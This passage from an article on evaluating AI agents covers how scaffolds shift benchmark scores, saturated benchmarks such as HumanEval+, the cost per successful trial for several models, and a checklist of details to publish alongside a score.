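Changing the scaffold can affect scores far more than any of this. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, the coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with a minimal scaffold and 34.9% with a more elaborate one, R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, which had been trained with R2E-Gym, scored only three points higher with it than with the minimal scaffold. Earlier comparisons of stronger models mostly found differences of a few points, so Devstral-2's 29-point gap is extreme, but it is large enough that a low score in an unfamiliar scaffold is weak evidence about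 the model's ability.

### When every agent passes

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best agents pass nearly all the tasks that can be passed, so it can't show which of them is better. Li and colleagues tested eight models on the 164 exercises of HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with extra tests, and all scored between 90.7% and 95.2%. On ThinkingBox-Bench, the same models ranged from 19.3% to 66.5%. The older model o3-pro was 3 points behind GPT-5.4 on HumanEval+ and 46 points behind on ThinkingBox-Bench. The two benchmarks test different skills, but a company that looked only at HumanEval+ could easily conclude that the cheaper of two models was good enough for any job.

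Progress also seems to slow as scores approach the maximum, because only the hardest tasks remain. Anthropic says the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5, because Qodo's tests used short tasks and the model had improved mostly on longer ones.

Terminal-Bench calls a task saturated when every model in the latest generation passes it five times out of five, and version 4.0 dropped two such tasks. Dropping them loses almost nothing when comparing those models, because a task that both always pass doesn't affect the difference between them. But it lowers every model's percentage, so a reader might think that agents had become worse.

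Evaluators can learn a little more from a saturated benchmark by counting the exercises a model passes on every attempt. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on HumanEval+, at 93.9% and 93.3%. But GPT-5.4 passed only 88.4% of the exercises all five times, compared with 92.7% for Sol. The gap is seven exercises, which is weak evidence that Sol is more consistent.

### What a success costs

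A higher score may not be worth the price. Li and colleagues estimated what each model's 10,140 trials would cost at public prices in September 2026:

| Model | All trials | Per successful trial | Per task passed 20 times out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $800 | $0.13 | $9.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | $870 | $0.13 | $6.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,721 | $0.29 | $7.45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $3,206 | $0.48 | $13.30 |

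The last column shows how much consistency a given budget buys, but its values would rise if the researchers ran more trials, so they aren't the price of a reliable agent.

None of these figures include the cost of a failure, which is often larger than the cost of running the model. Opus costs 23 cents more per trial than GPT-5.4 and succeeds 1.1 percentage points more often, though a lead that small could be chance. If the lead is real, Opus is worth the extra money only when a failure costs the company more than about $20.

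Price per token can also mislead, because a model with a lower price can use enough extra tokens to cost more to run. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, while the larger Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

### What to publish with a score

Two scores are comparable only if the agents attempted the same tasks under the same conditions and the evaluators counted the results in the same way. A report therefore needs to include everything that could move the score by more than the difference it claims. This is what an invented report on a refund agent might contain:

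| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | The exact model and scaffold versions, the temperature and the instructions |
| Tasks | Version 2.1 of the suite, 400 tasks in 80 groups, none left out |
| Trials | Five per task, with all of them counted |
| Passing rule | Correct records and no policy violation; tone reported separately |
| Other models used | The versions and instructions of the simulated user and the LLM judge |
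| Resources | 4 GB of memory guaranteed and 12 GB at most, a one-hour limit, no internet access |
| Crashes | 1.2% of trials, rerun once and then counted as failures |
| Result | 71% of trials passed, with a 95% interval of 66–76% that allows for the groups |
| Consistency | 52% of tasks passed five times out of five, by the standard estimator |
| Baseline | An agent that does nothing passes 6% |
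| Cost | $0.21 per trial, including failed ones |

The most useful addition is a file with the result of every trial. With it, others can compare two agents task by task, remove a task that turns out to be faulty, or recalculate pass^k with a different formula.
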